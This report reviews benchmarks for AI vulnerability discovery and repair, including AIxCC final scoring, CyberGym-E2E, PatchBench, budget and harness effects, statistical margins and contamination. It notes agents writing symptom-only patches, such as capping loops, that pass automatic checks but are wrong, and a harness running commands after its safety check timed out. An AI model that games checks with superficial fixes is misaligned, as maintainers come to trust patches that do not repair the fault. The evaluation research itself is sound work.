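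If any bug counts, it is also hard to say how difficult a task is. This problem is clearest in FrontierCyber, which has no planted bugs. According to Help Net Security, FrontierCyber estimates each target's difficulty before the run, using factors such as the programming language, how many people have already searched the system, how often they found bugs there and how strong its defences are. It then compares the estimate with what the models achieve. In CyberGym-E2E, the difficulty of a task under S3 depends on the easiest bug that the fuzz target can reach, which may be unrelated to the recorded one.

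## How did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge test complete systems?

The automatic systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge had more to manage than an agent in CyberGym-E2E. They had to handle dozens of projects over several days, finding, proving and repairing bugs and deciding where to spend their budgets. DARPA ran the competition from 2023 to August 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final.

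### Six days without a human

The scored round opened on 26 June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the organisers cut off the teams' access to their own cloud accounts at the start, so nobody could restart a crashed system. The systems could reach approved commercial models and the files they needed to build each project, but not the rest of the internet. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for model use.

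Much of the detail about the final comes from *SoK*, a 2026 review by the organisers and members of three finalist teams. It has the same short title as the survey of vulnerability repair cited earlier. The scored round had 48 challenges drawn from 24 OSS-Fuzz projects, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The projects ranged in size from libexif, with 16,000 lines of code, to Wireshark, with 4.9 million. The 63 planted bugs covered 34 types of weakness, and the organisers based most of the bugs on past vulnerabilities.

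There were two kinds of challenge:

- In the 16 full scans, a system had twelve hours to search a whole project, and 33 of the planted bugs were here.
- In the 32 delta scans, it also received a code change and had six hours to find bugs that the change introduced or exposed. If the change switched on an old, faulty feature, for example, that fault counted, because the program could not crash there before.

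A system could face eight challenges at once, as Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, explain in the winning team's report.

Eight of the delta scans contained no planted bug, so a system could score for discovery there only by finding a real one. This probably explains why one of the five challenges for curl, a tool for transferring data, was listed with no vulnerabilities. In the blog post *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), curl's maintainer wondered if that challenge was a trick question.

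The organisers also sent the systems 13 warnings in the format that code-scanning tools use. Eight were true and five were false, and the systems had to judge which were true.

### How a system earned points

DARPA published the scoring rule before the final. A team's total was the sum of its challenge scores:

```
challenge score = accuracy × (PoCs + patches + judged warnings + bundles)

each PoC             = 2 × t
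each patch           = 6 × t
each judged warning  = 1 × t
each bundle          = ± (0.5 × (its PoC's points + its patch's points) + b)

t        = 0.5 + time left / (2 × time allowed)
accuracy = 1 − (1 − r)^4
r        = correct submissions / (correct + incorrect submissions)
```

The time factor t falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0.5 at the deadline. A bundle is a claim that certain submissions belong to the same bug. Its points, b, are 3 if it links a PoC, a patch and a warning, 2 if it links a patch and a warning, 1 if it links a PoC and a warning, and 0 if it links a PoC and a patch. A wrong link makes the bundle's points negative.

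A patch had to build, pass the functional tests and stop every PoC that any team or the organisers had for that bug. The organisers reviewed the patches after the round. A system could earn points for a patch without a PoC, which the 2024 semifinal did not allow.

Suppose the organisers plant the image library's missing length check in a six-hour delta scan. One system competes as follows:

1. After 1.5 hours it submits the four-byte PoC. With 4.5 hours left, t is 0.5 + 4.5/12 = 0.875, so the PoC earns 1.75 points.
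2. After two hours it submits a patch that rejects any file starting with 200. Another team's PoC starts with 50 and still crashes the program, so the patch earns nothing.
3. After three hours it submits the proper fix, which earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points.
4. It bundles the proper fix with its PoC and earns 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.5) = 3.125 points.

The points add up to 9.375. Three of the four submissions were correct, so r is 0.75 and accuracy is 1 − 0.25^4 ≈ 0.996. The final score is about 9.34, so the wrong patch lowered it by only 0.04 points.

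If the system had stopped at step 2 and bundled the wrong patch with its PoC, it would have earned 1.75 for the PoC and lost 0.875 on the bundle. With one correct submission in three, accuracy would be about 0.80 and the score about 0.70. In the final, seven of the eight incorrect bundles failed because their patches did not work.

Duplicates of a valid PoC did not lower accuracy. Patches that built but failed the functional tests did not lower it either, since developers often revise a patch after a failed test. But an extra patch for a bug the system had already fixed counted as incorrect.

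### What the systems found and fixed

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal, the shares were 37% found and 25% patched. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the bugs that teams identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted bugs and 80% of the 54 found. Some accounts, including Kim and colleagues', use an earlier total of 70 planted bugs, which DARPA later corrected.

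DARPA also counted 18 bugs that nobody had planted, 6 in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches for them. The later review reports 25 such bugs in ten projects, 12 of them patched. It does not explain the difference, which may reflect further checking after the results came out.

The table uses the review's figures for all seven finalists.

| System (team) | Final score | PoC points | Patch points | Bundle points | Patches judged correct | Money spent |
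|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 136.2 | 83.8% of 37 | $103,300 |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 65.1 | 79.2% of 24 | $39,600 |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 49.8 | 31.7% of 63 | $31,800 |
| FuzzingBrain (All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain) | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 26.4 | 23.3% of 60 | $75,400 |
| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 25.3 | 100% of 11 | $57,800 |
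| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 75.0% of 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse (Lacrosse) | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 33.3% of 3 | $7,800 |

The top three systems were Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck, whose teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million respectively. Atlantis ran many bug-finding methods side by side and had eight different patching agents. Buttercup split the work into fixed steps and relied on cheaper models. According to Trail of Bits (2025), Buttercup produced the largest patch of the competition, at over 300 lines. RoboDuck left the most decisions to its agents. The three systems later finished in the same order on PatchBench.

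Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. According to AIxCC's award ceremony slides, a task is any single success, whether a PoC, a patch, a judged warning or a bundle. At $152 each, the teams' total spending of $359,000 would cover about 2,400 successes, but the review lists only 590 submissions after removing duplicates, and some of those were wrong. The average therefore probably includes duplicates, such as the more than 1,200 PoCs that Lacrosse produced for a single bug. Atlantis had 31 patches accepted, at about $3,300 each including the cost of finding the bugs.

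### Crashes that had nothing to do with security

The review attributes most of the gap between the teams' scores to whether their systems kept running. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early but stopped gaining points after the third and fourth of the seven phases, probably because of a Wireshark challenge that needed roughly a terabyte of disk space for its 47 fuzz targets of about 21 gigabytes each. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. BugBuster earned more PoC points than any system except Atlantis, but lost most of its patch points because of a fault in its submission code. Even Atlantis silently failed on every challenge from Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents.

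To estimate how well the systems should have done, the review tested simpler methods on each planted bug separately. Ordinary fuzzing, with 16 processor cores and up to six hours per fuzz target, found 34 of the 63 bugs. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter rules. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given a PoC and crash report for each bug, correctly fixed 33. The review concludes that a system applying such basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

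Language models still helped six systems each find between 7 and 16 bugs that the fuzzing had missed. Of the 22 different bugs, 15 were in delta scans, where the code change shows a model where to look. In other cases, models worked out how to build inputs that had to match a text pattern or pass through a compression step before reaching the fault.

Systems also missed bugs because of how they tested inputs. One bug in systemd, which manages services on Linux, caused a crash only when the program processed the same input a second time. The organisers ran inputs 100 times, but systems that checked only once threw away valid PoCs. A bug in dav1d, a video decoder, needed a sanitizer other than AddressSanitizer, and only Buttercup handled it correctly.

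The ranking is therefore weak evidence of which system was best at security work. A low score may reflect an outage, and the teams' logs were often too sparse to tell whether one did. The final also ran only once, so nobody knows how much the order would change in a second run.

### Patches that were wrong despite passing

For 53 of the 63 bugs, Claude Code produced patches that built, stopped the PoC and passed the functional tests. Two experts reviewed these patches and found 20 (38%) wrong. A small agent taken from Atlantis did worse, with 26 of 57 wrong (46%). Running Claude Code on all the bugs cost about $120 in model use, but checking its patches took a person a week.

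One patch for libavif, an image library, stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Commons Compress, a Java library for archive files, needed only a check that links inside an archive did not point outside it, but one patch rewrote the links. When a program never finished, agents often limited how many times the loop could run without correcting the mistake that kept it going.

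According to Shen and colleagues' summary, the review found that 16% to 38% of the patches from Team Atlanta and Claude Code that passed all automatic checks were wrong. The 38% comes from the experiment above, while the 16% is the share of Atlantis's 37 submissions that the organisers judged incorrect. Atlantis had to find its own bugs and could hold back patches it doubted, so the figures do not show that it would have made less than half as many errors on the same bugs. Wrong patches did get past the winning system's checks too.

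The more accurate systems tended to test patches against several PoCs, fuzz the patched program or ask a model to criticise the patch. Artiphishell fuzzed each patched project for five minutes, and none of its patches were judged incorrect, but it submitted only 11.

The finalists and the two agents in the experiment all failed to fix the same seven Java bugs. Four were infinite loops, and one was a text pattern that took extremely long to match. A program that hangs leaves no useful crash stack, so an agent has little information about where the fault is.

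### Ten agent configurations on the same crashes

In February 2026, Team Atlanta gave the 63 crashes to ten combinations of model and agent harness. The harnesses were Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Copilot, and the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each agent got the project, the PoC and the crash log. It had up to three attempts and saw the error output after each failure. The team then read all 630 patches by hand.

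The best configurations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 bugs (71%), and the weakest about 36 (57%). Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had fixed 33 across three runs combined in the review's experiment. Each 2026 configuration ran only once, so the real improvement was probably larger than it looks.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness. Claude Opus 4.6 did clearly better than Opus 4.5, while changing the harness around the same model usually changed the result by only a few patches. Models did not consistently do better in their own company's harness. Copilot did better with Opus 4.6 than Claude Code did, and better with GPT-5.3 Codex than OpenAI's Codex harness did.

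These comparisons are weaker evidence than the first one suggests, because one run on 63 bugs has a margin of error of about seven patches either way. A gap of a few patches between harnesses could be chance, so the rerun shows only that any harness effect was small. All four harnesses were also mature products that could search code and run commands, and the agents did not have to find the bugs. The harness could matter more for the long searches in the final.

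Between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were still wrong. Team Atlanta sorted the 145 wrong patches by cause, listing some under more than one. The largest group, with 55 entries, changed the program's normal behavior, and 38 entries treated the symptom instead of the root cause. In a Wireshark task, many agents' patches still trusted a length taken from the network packet, which an attacker controls.

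Team Atlanta also gave the passing patches from several agents to GPT-5.3 Codex, which chose one without knowing which were correct. Its choices matched or beat the best single agent in almost every comparison. Choosing among three patches worked about as well as choosing among ten, probably because a bad patch is easier to recognise next to a good one.

### Are planted bugs a fair test?

A planted bug cannot be in a model's training data, but the rest of the project is public, so a system could find the bug by comparing the competition's version with the public one. DARPA treated this as grounds for disqualification, along with searching for code that looked as though the organisers had written it. A benchmark without internet restrictions and auditors would have trouble enforcing such rules.

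The bugs can also be unnatural. In curl, the organisers added three invented network protocols, each with a crude error that made the program use an invalid memory address. Curl's maintainer calls these bugs "rather straight forward" and suspects that many current tools would find them, but did not look closely at the other projects. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) similarly reports that fuzzers found artificially inserted bugs faster than natural ones, based on over 733,000 processor-hours of fuzzing. That study tested methods for inserting bugs, so its results may not apply to bugs the organisers wrote by hand.

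AIxCC's *Littoral Bonsai*, the organisers' notes on the systemd challenge, describes all four planted bugs as trivial to find by fuzzing. One is "essentially a backdoor", and two recreate old OSS-Fuzz bugs. The organisers used easy bugs because they wanted to test repair and the ability to recognise several crashes as one bug. One of the bugs arises because the program keeps two records of where a piece of text begins, and they can differ. An agent might add a bounds check, but the organisers say a maintainer would accept only a patch that removes the faulty record. On the systemd challenge, five teams scored with a PoC and three with a patch.

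The gap was wider in a full scan of Apache POI, which contained two straightforward backdoors. AIxCC's *Arch Assembly Full* lists five teams with a scoring PoC and none with a scoring patch. Atlantis's failure on POI accounts for only one of the missing teams. Bugs that are easy to find can therefore still be a useful test of repair, but they make the 86% discovery rate a weaker guide to how many natural bugs the systems would find. The systems did find some natural bugs, but nobody knows how many others those projects contained.

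The accuracy penalty took away only 7.2% of RoboDuck's points, although more than two-thirds of its counted patches were incorrect. The loss was small because the rule calculates accuracy separately for each challenge, and most of the errors came in bursts on a few challenges. It still gave second place to Buttercup, which had about 220 points before the penalty, compared with about 227 for RoboDuck. A maintainer who had to read all 63 patches might have ranked the two systems further apart.

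Writing bugs by hand also takes a lot of time, and Shen and colleagues argue that it does not scale. With only 63 bugs, each one is worth 1.6 percentage points, and harder bugs would take the organisers even longer to write. Other researchers can reuse the competition's challenges and infrastructure through AIxCC's *Open Source Archive*, which also links to the seven systems. But once the bugs and their fixes are public, later models may learn them in training, and the organisers would have to plant new ones.

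## How much of a score comes from the test setup rather than the model?

In Shen and colleagues' PatchBench results, the four agents that ran only GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 29.6% (RoboDuck) and 59.2% (Codex). That difference of almost 30 points is nearly twice the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness.

The harness, budget, prompt, computer and number of attempts can each change a score even when the model stays the same. Few studies vary these one at a time, and some of the best-known effects come from a single run.

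### Time and money

Shi and colleagues varied the limits on CyberGym-E2E's end-to-end task for four models. The figures are the share of the first 615 tasks in which the agent found, proved and repaired at least one vulnerability. In the three time columns, Claude Opus 4.5 had no cost limit.

| Model | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 90 minutes | $1 | $2 | $5 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.9% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 11.0% | 19.2% |
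| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 2.0% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.3% | 15.3% | 20.7% | 4.4% | 8.1% | 14.5% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 20.8% | 22.6% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 17.4% | 22.6% |

Which model ranks first depends on the budget. Of the four models, Opus 4.5 ranks last with a $1 limit, third with a $10 limit, and first with 90 minutes and no dollar limit. It costs much more per token (a small unit of text that a model reads or writes) than the other three, so a dollar limit stops it earlier.

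Shi and colleagues conclude that longer time limits bring diminishing returns. This is true of GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro, but Opus 4.5 gained 9.3 points from the second half hour and 10.9 from the third. Opus 4.5 was probably still finding bugs when time ran out, so 34.1% is probably not the highest score it could reach.

The effect was larger for Claude Opus 4.6 on the full 920 tasks, where its score rose from 37.9% with the $10 limit to 62.6% without it. GPT-5.4, tested with the limit, scored 65.9%. That is 28 points above the Opus run with the limit but only about three above the run without it, a gap that could be due to chance.

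Raising PatchBench's spending limit from $5 to $25 barely improved repair scores for Codex and the other two agents that Shen and colleagues retested. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 went from 56.8% to 58.2%, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 44.1% to 46.4%.

The two Opus 4.6 runs used the same model, harness and tasks, so they allow a cleaner comparison than PatchBench and CyberGym-E2E, which differ in many ways. Lifting the cost limit added 24.7 points in the end-to-end setting and 1.7 points in the patch-only setting.

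The likely reason is that a patching agent starts with a PoC and a crash report, which show it where to begin, and stops when the PoC no longer crashes the program. It usually stops before its budget runs out, so more money wouldn't help. On PatchBench, Codex used up its $5 on only 6.6% of tasks, and OpenHands with GPT-5 never did, although it solved just 42.3%. An agent looking for a bug gets no clear signal until something crashes, and each wrong guess requires more reading and perhaps another slow build.

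A $5 limit therefore has little effect on scores in a test of repair, but it partly determines scores in a test of discovery. The right limit depends on the purpose of the test. A company choosing a tool may want to know what an agent can do for $10. Somebody estimating how dangerous a model could be should lift the limit, since a serious attacker can spend more.

Time limits also cause trouble on public leaderboards. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes a case from a benchmark of general command-line tasks. OpenBlock Labs submitted an apparent top score, but it had given its agent 30 minutes for every task, when most tasks allow five. The maintainers removed the score. The company reran the agent with the proper limits and regained first place, which showed that the extra time had not decided the ranking.

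### The agent harness

Shi and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both Claude Code and OpenHands, with the same limits of $10 and 90 minutes. Claude Code scored 77.4% to OpenHands's 68.9% in the patch-only setting, and 10.6% to 5.4% in the end-to-end setting. With 615 tasks, neither gap is likely to be due to chance.

According to the paper's log analysis, OpenHands tended to read whole files into the model's working memory, even when only a few lines mattered. Claude Code searched for a pattern and read the lines around it, and it kept a to-do list that helped it avoid reading the same file twice. Reading whole files costs more and fills the memory sooner, so part of the score difference between the two harnesses may come from the cost limit. Running OpenHands without that limit would show how much.

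The PatchBench results suggest that the effect also depends on the model. OpenHands was within a point of Codex when both used GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was 8.9 points behind Claude Code when both used Claude Opus 4.8. Budget limits don't explain the 8.9-point gap, because both agents hit them about equally often (8.5% and 8.9% of tasks). The gap is only slightly larger than chance would often produce, so the true difference may be smaller.

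Buttercup and RoboDuck did far worse than the general agents with the same model. Shen and colleagues trace most of the two systems' failures to the frameworks. In 23.5% of tasks, Buttercup wrote no patch because the component that fetches code relevant to a crash found nothing useful. RoboDuck ends the run if a patch fails to apply and it has no earlier one to fall back on. It also lets the model quit when it isn't confident, which scores the same as a wrong patch on PatchBench.

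The published percentages support this account. Among patches that stopped the PoC, 61% of Codex's, 59% of Buttercup's and 64% of RoboDuck's also passed every other check. The two competition systems, Buttercup and RoboDuck, may have been left with the easier bugs, but there is no sign that their finished patches were worse. They lost mostly because they failed to produce a patch.

Atlantis stopped the PoC in 92.0% of tasks, but only 53% of those patches passed all the other checks. Some of its patching agents date from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, when models planned badly and a strict procedure helped them. One agent, Martian, may change only a single function per patch. Another rewrites its whole set of patches from a fixed template on every attempt. Shen and colleagues think such rules now waste money and keep newer models from exploring the code. The comparison isn't exact,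 because Atlantis also used Claude Opus 4.8 and had a larger budget.

The small differences Team Atlanta found between harnesses don't conflict with this, because its test compared mature general products and included no ageing specialised system.

Many published comparisons change the harness and the model together, so a reader can't tell which one caused the gain. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) makes this criticism of work on automated penetration testing (attacking a computer system with its owner's permission). Papers in that field often report high scores for a complicated new harness that also runs on a newer model.

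CyberGym's leaderboard also mixes the effects of the model and the setup. Its best entries in August 2026 were systems built by security teams, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's own entries stood at about 84%. TrendAI says that its 97% system sends simple tasks to conventional methods first, and that 30% of its PoCs involved no call to a language model. A good model might have solved many of those roughly 440 tasks anyway, but the 97% doesn't measure what the system's models can do alone.

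### What the prompt gives away

In the Northwestern study, Le and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt by running Claude Sonnet 4 in the OpenCode harness twice on their 112 past bugs. In one run, the prompt included the scripts that build the project and run its tests. In the other, the agent had to work out how to do both from the project's files. The table gives the number of patches that passed.

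| Language | Cases | Stops the PoC, no scripts | Stops the PoC, with scripts | Developer's test, no scripts | Developer's test, with scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 25 | 18 | 23 | 7 | 9 |
| Go | 62 | 45 | 43 | 25 | 26 |
| Rust | 25 | 20 | 21 | 14 | 14 |
| All | 112 | 83 | 87 | 46 | 49 |

The share of patches that stopped the PoC rose from 72% to 92% in C and C++ but hardly changed in Go and Rust, as Le and colleagues had predicted. Nearly all Go and Rust projects build with the same standard command, so an agent doesn't need to be told what it is. C and C++ projects use several different build systems, often with their own scripts, and an agent that can't compile the code can't check its patch.

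Few benchmarks make clear what the agent is told. Le and colleagues reviewed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found none that had measured the effect of build instructions. SEC-bench puts the build scripts in the container but doesn't document whether the agent is told about them.

A second experiment added the PoC to the prompt. In Go, the agent received the PoC's source code, which is a short program that calls the faulty function. The share of patches that stopped the PoC rose from 69.4% (43 of 62 cases) to 95.2% (59 of 62), far too large a change to be chance. In C and C++, the agent received the location of an input file, and the score stayed at 23 of 25.

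Le and colleagues conclude that a PoC helps if the agent can read it. A program shows which function to call and what should happen, while a file of raw bytes shows only that something crashes. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, for three reasons:

- The C and C++ cases had little room to improve. The agent already stopped 23 of 25 PoCs without seeing them, partly because the bug descriptions included a crash report.
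- The two groups differ in language as well as in format, and in how the agent got the PoC (in the prompt itself, or as a file to open).
- Many of the C and C++ PoCs weren't raw bytes. The study's own list of cases marks only 10 of the 25 as binary. Ten are text files, such as XML documents and Vim scripts, and five are source programs.

A fairer test would give the same C bugs to the agent in both formats.

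The gain in Go also needs careful reading, because the PoC is one of the checks that decide the score, and an agent that sees it knows exactly what its patch has to stop. Sixteen more patches stopped the PoC, but only four more passed the developer's hidden test. Most of the improvement probably came from passing the PoC check rather than from repairing the code.

### Faults that look like a weak model

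Some parts of the setup lower a score unintentionally. In some of their Claude Code runs, Le and colleagues noticed that agents took tens of minutes to run commands that finished in under a second when a person typed them. The agent's own record showed nothing wrong.

The cause was in the log of the proxy, a program that passed the agent's requests on to the model. Before running each command, Claude Code sent a request to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to check whether the command was safe. The researchers hadn't set up the proxy to reach that model, so every request hung for about two minutes before Claude Code timed out and ran the command anyway. At that rate, fifteen commands would use up the study's usual half-hour limit.

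The delay does the most harm on large projects, where an agent has to run many commands to find its way around. On a leaderboard, the model would appear unable to handle large codebases. The researchers fixed the delay by using a little-known setting to send the safety check to a model the proxy could reach.

Scoring scripts can fail too. In Fiber, a correct patch counted as a failure because the agent's own test kept the script from inserting the maintainers' test. The script inserts that test as a set of line-by-line edits and abandons all of them if the lines around any edit no longer match. Le and colleagues report that SWE-bench and its multi-language successor add their hidden tests the same way, and they recommend that benchmarks record such cases as pipeline faults.

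Limits on processor and memory use also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports testing one Claude model with one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. At the strictest setting, each container got exactly the resources the benchmark recommends and was shut down if it exceeded them. The success rate was six percentage points higher at the loosest setting, which had no limit.

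Giving agents up to about three times the recommended resources mostly prevented accidental shutdowns. These errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the score didn't clearly change, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose faster than the errors fell because agents could install large packages or run heavy test suites, which made the test itself easier. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points.

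Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a vulnerability benchmark. The effect could be larger there, because the agents repeatedly compile big C projects and the sanitizers need extra memory. Le and colleagues do report what they used, 16 processor cores and 32 gigabytes of memory. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to choose the limits for version 4.0, and they report fewer timeouts and errors than in the previous version.

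### How much could be chance?

Even with an identical setup, a score is an estimate from a limited number of tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of similar bugs, the usual 95% margin of error is

```
margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )        p = score,  n = number of tasks
```

For Codex on PatchBench, p is 0.592 and n is 213, which gives 0.066, or 6.6 points either way. The margin shrinks slowly as tests grow:

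| Tasks | Example | Margin for a score near 59% |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | C and C++ cases in the Northwestern study | 19 points |
| 63 | Planted bugs in DARPA's final | 12 points |
| 112 | All cases in the Northwestern study | 9 points |
| 213 | PatchBench | 6.6 points |
| 920 | CyberGym-E2E | 3.2 points |
| 1,507 | CyberGym | 2.5 points |

The formula assumes the tasks are independent. Half of CyberGym-E2E's tasks come from ten projects, and bugs in the same project have a lot in common, so the benchmark's real margin of error is probably wider than the formula gives.

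PatchBench's top three agents solved 126, 124 and 121 tasks, which is too close to rank them. All three faced the same tasks, so a paired comparison is possible, using only the tasks where two agents had different results. This is often more sensitive, but it couldn't separate even the first and third agents. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if Codex (126) solved every task that Claude Code (121) solved, plus five more. If the two were equally good, all five differences would still favour the same agent about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5^5), which is above the usual 5% threshold.

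The 20-point effect of build instructions has the same weakness. It comes from 23 successes against 18, out of 25 cases, in one run each. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a probability of about 0.14 of seeing a difference at least this large if the instructions did nothing. A paired test would give between 0.06 and 0.18, depending on how the two sets of results overlapped, but it would need the results for each case. Le and colleagues treat 20 points as too big for run-to-run variation. The effect is probably real, since they predicted it and the explanation makes sense, but its size is much less certain. Repeating the 25 cases a few times would settle the matter cheaply.

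The agent itself is a second source of chance, because it may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three openly available models in two harnesses on the 500 ordinary software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each setting. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the models' deliberate randomness to zero didn't help, because the servers that run them add small variations. Two runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different plans.

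Scores on vulnerability benchmarks with fewer tasks should vary more between runs. A typical standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks would be about 3 points on the Northwestern study's 112. Current frontier models may be steadier than the three Bjarnason and colleagues tested, but most results in this report come from one run per task, which isn't enough to tell.

### One attempt or the best of thirty

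Chance can also raise an agent's score if the test allows repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) gives two CyberGym scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With one attempt per task and a $2 limit, it reproduced 28.9% of the vulnerabilities. With 30 attempts and no cost limit, it reproduced 66.7% at least once.

Two things changed between these scores, but the repeated attempts probably account for most of the difference. Thirty attempts cost about $45 per task, or $1.50 each, so the average attempt would have fit within the old limit.

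The second score also shows that the tasks vary widely in difficulty. If the model had a 28.9% chance of solving every task on each attempt, 30 independent attempts would solve practically all of them (1 − 0.711^30 ≈ 0.99996). A third of the tasks stayed unsolved, so the model's chance on those must have been close to zero, while it often succeeded on others.

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts. The first, written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate both from m runs of each task, of which c succeeded, and then average over the tasks:

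```
pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)              C(a, b) = ways to choose b items from a
```

If an agent solves a task in 5 of 10 runs, its ordinary score on that task is 50%. Its pass@2, the chance that at least one of two runs drawn from those ten succeeded, is 1 − 10/45, or 78%. Its pass^2, the chance that both succeeded, is 10/45, or 22%. In one experiment, the model DeepSWE-preview was scored three ways on the same tasks. It got 34.4% on one attempt, 52.9% on the best of five, and 15.5% if all five had to succeed.

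The best-of-several score suits attacks, because an attacker needs only one working attempt and can see which one worked. It suits patches much less, because a maintainer with thirty patches that all stop the PoC still has to find out which of them repair the fault. An unattended repair tool has to get the patch right the first time, so the single-attempt score is the relevant one for it, and pass^k shows how far a team could rely on the tool to fix the same kind of bug repeatedly.

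A single "attempt" can also include retries. Team Atlanta gave its agents feedback between tries, while PatchBench's agents could rerun the PoC at any time but never saw the other checks. Comparing their scores would be misleading even if the bugs were the same.

### What a report should disclose

Le and colleagues propose a checklist for papers on automated patching, which covers the prompt, the tools, the source code, the checks and the failures. The experiments on budgets, computers and repeated runs add several more items. To let somebody else reproduce a score, a report should give:

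- the exact model, its reasoning setting, whether its safeguards were on, and the name and version of the harness, including any other models that the harness calls;
- the full prompt, with any build commands, bug description, crash report or PoC that the agent received;
- the agent's tools and network access, and how the researchers prepared the copy of the project, since leftover files or history can contain the answer;
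- the limits on time, money, turns, processor and memory, and how often runs hit each of them;
- the number of attempts per task, what the agent learned between them, and whether one success was enough;
- the version of the benchmark, the number of tasks and every check that a success had to pass;
- the result for each task in each run, with refusals, timeouts and pipeline faults marked separately from wrong answers.

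## Can an agent pass by remembering or looking up the answer?

An agent can get the answer without working it out if the answer was in the model's training data (contamination) or if the agent finds it during the test (leakage). Suppose the fix for the invented image library has been on GitHub since 2019. A model trained on the fix might write the length check in `read_header` from memory. An agent with the project's full version history could find it with one command.

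Contamination and leakage need different remedies. Cutting off the network doesn't remove what a model already knows, and disguising an old bug doesn't help if the agent can read the answer in a file. Leakage also leaves traces in the record of a run. The evidence for contamination is mostly indirect, because it usually leaves no such traces and AI companies rarely publish their training data.

### Bugs from before and after the training cutoff

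A model can't have learned in training about a bug that became public after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. If memory helps, the model should do better on older bugs than on newer ones. Wang and colleagues made this comparison on CyberGym for four models, each with more than 50 newer bugs to test, and Shi and colleagues made it on CyberGym-E2E for two models. The last column gives the probability, from Fisher's exact test, of a gap at least this large if the cutoff had no effect.

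| Benchmark | Model | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 0.87 |
| CyberGym | GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 0.13 |
| CyberGym | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 0.86 |
| CyberGym | o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | 0.77 |
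| CyberGym-E2E | Claude Opus 4.5, $10 limit | 19.4% | 18.8% | 1.00 |
| CyberGym-E2E | Claude Opus 4.5, no cost limit | 34.2% | 34.8% | 0.89 |
| CyberGym-E2E | GPT-5.2, $10 limit | 21.7% | 13.0% | 0.19 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and both teams conclude that memory has little effect on their scores. CyberGym's level 0 results give some further support. At that level, the agent gets no description of the bug, so remembering it should be especially useful, but GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of the newer bugs (5 of 142), the same as its rate on the whole benchmark.

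But these tests could easily miss a real effect. Shi and colleagues don't give the number of newer bugs, but their percentages and probabilities fit about 69 for Opus 4.5 and 46 for GPT-5.2. If so, GPT-5.2 solved 6 of 46, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 5% to 26%. If the measured drop from 21.7% to 13.0% were real, memory would account for two-fifths of the model's score on older bugs. An 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size would take about 200 newer bugs.

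The date that separates the two groups is also imprecise. Developers usually publish a fix some weeks before OSS-Fuzz makes its report on the bug public, so a model may have been trained on the fixes for a few of the "newer" bugs.

On CyberGym-E2E, remembering the recorded fix probably doesn't explain most of GPT-5.4's successes. A patch based on that fix would normally stop the original PoC (stage S4), but the patches in about two-thirds of the successes did not. The agent could still have remembered fixes for the other bugs it found.

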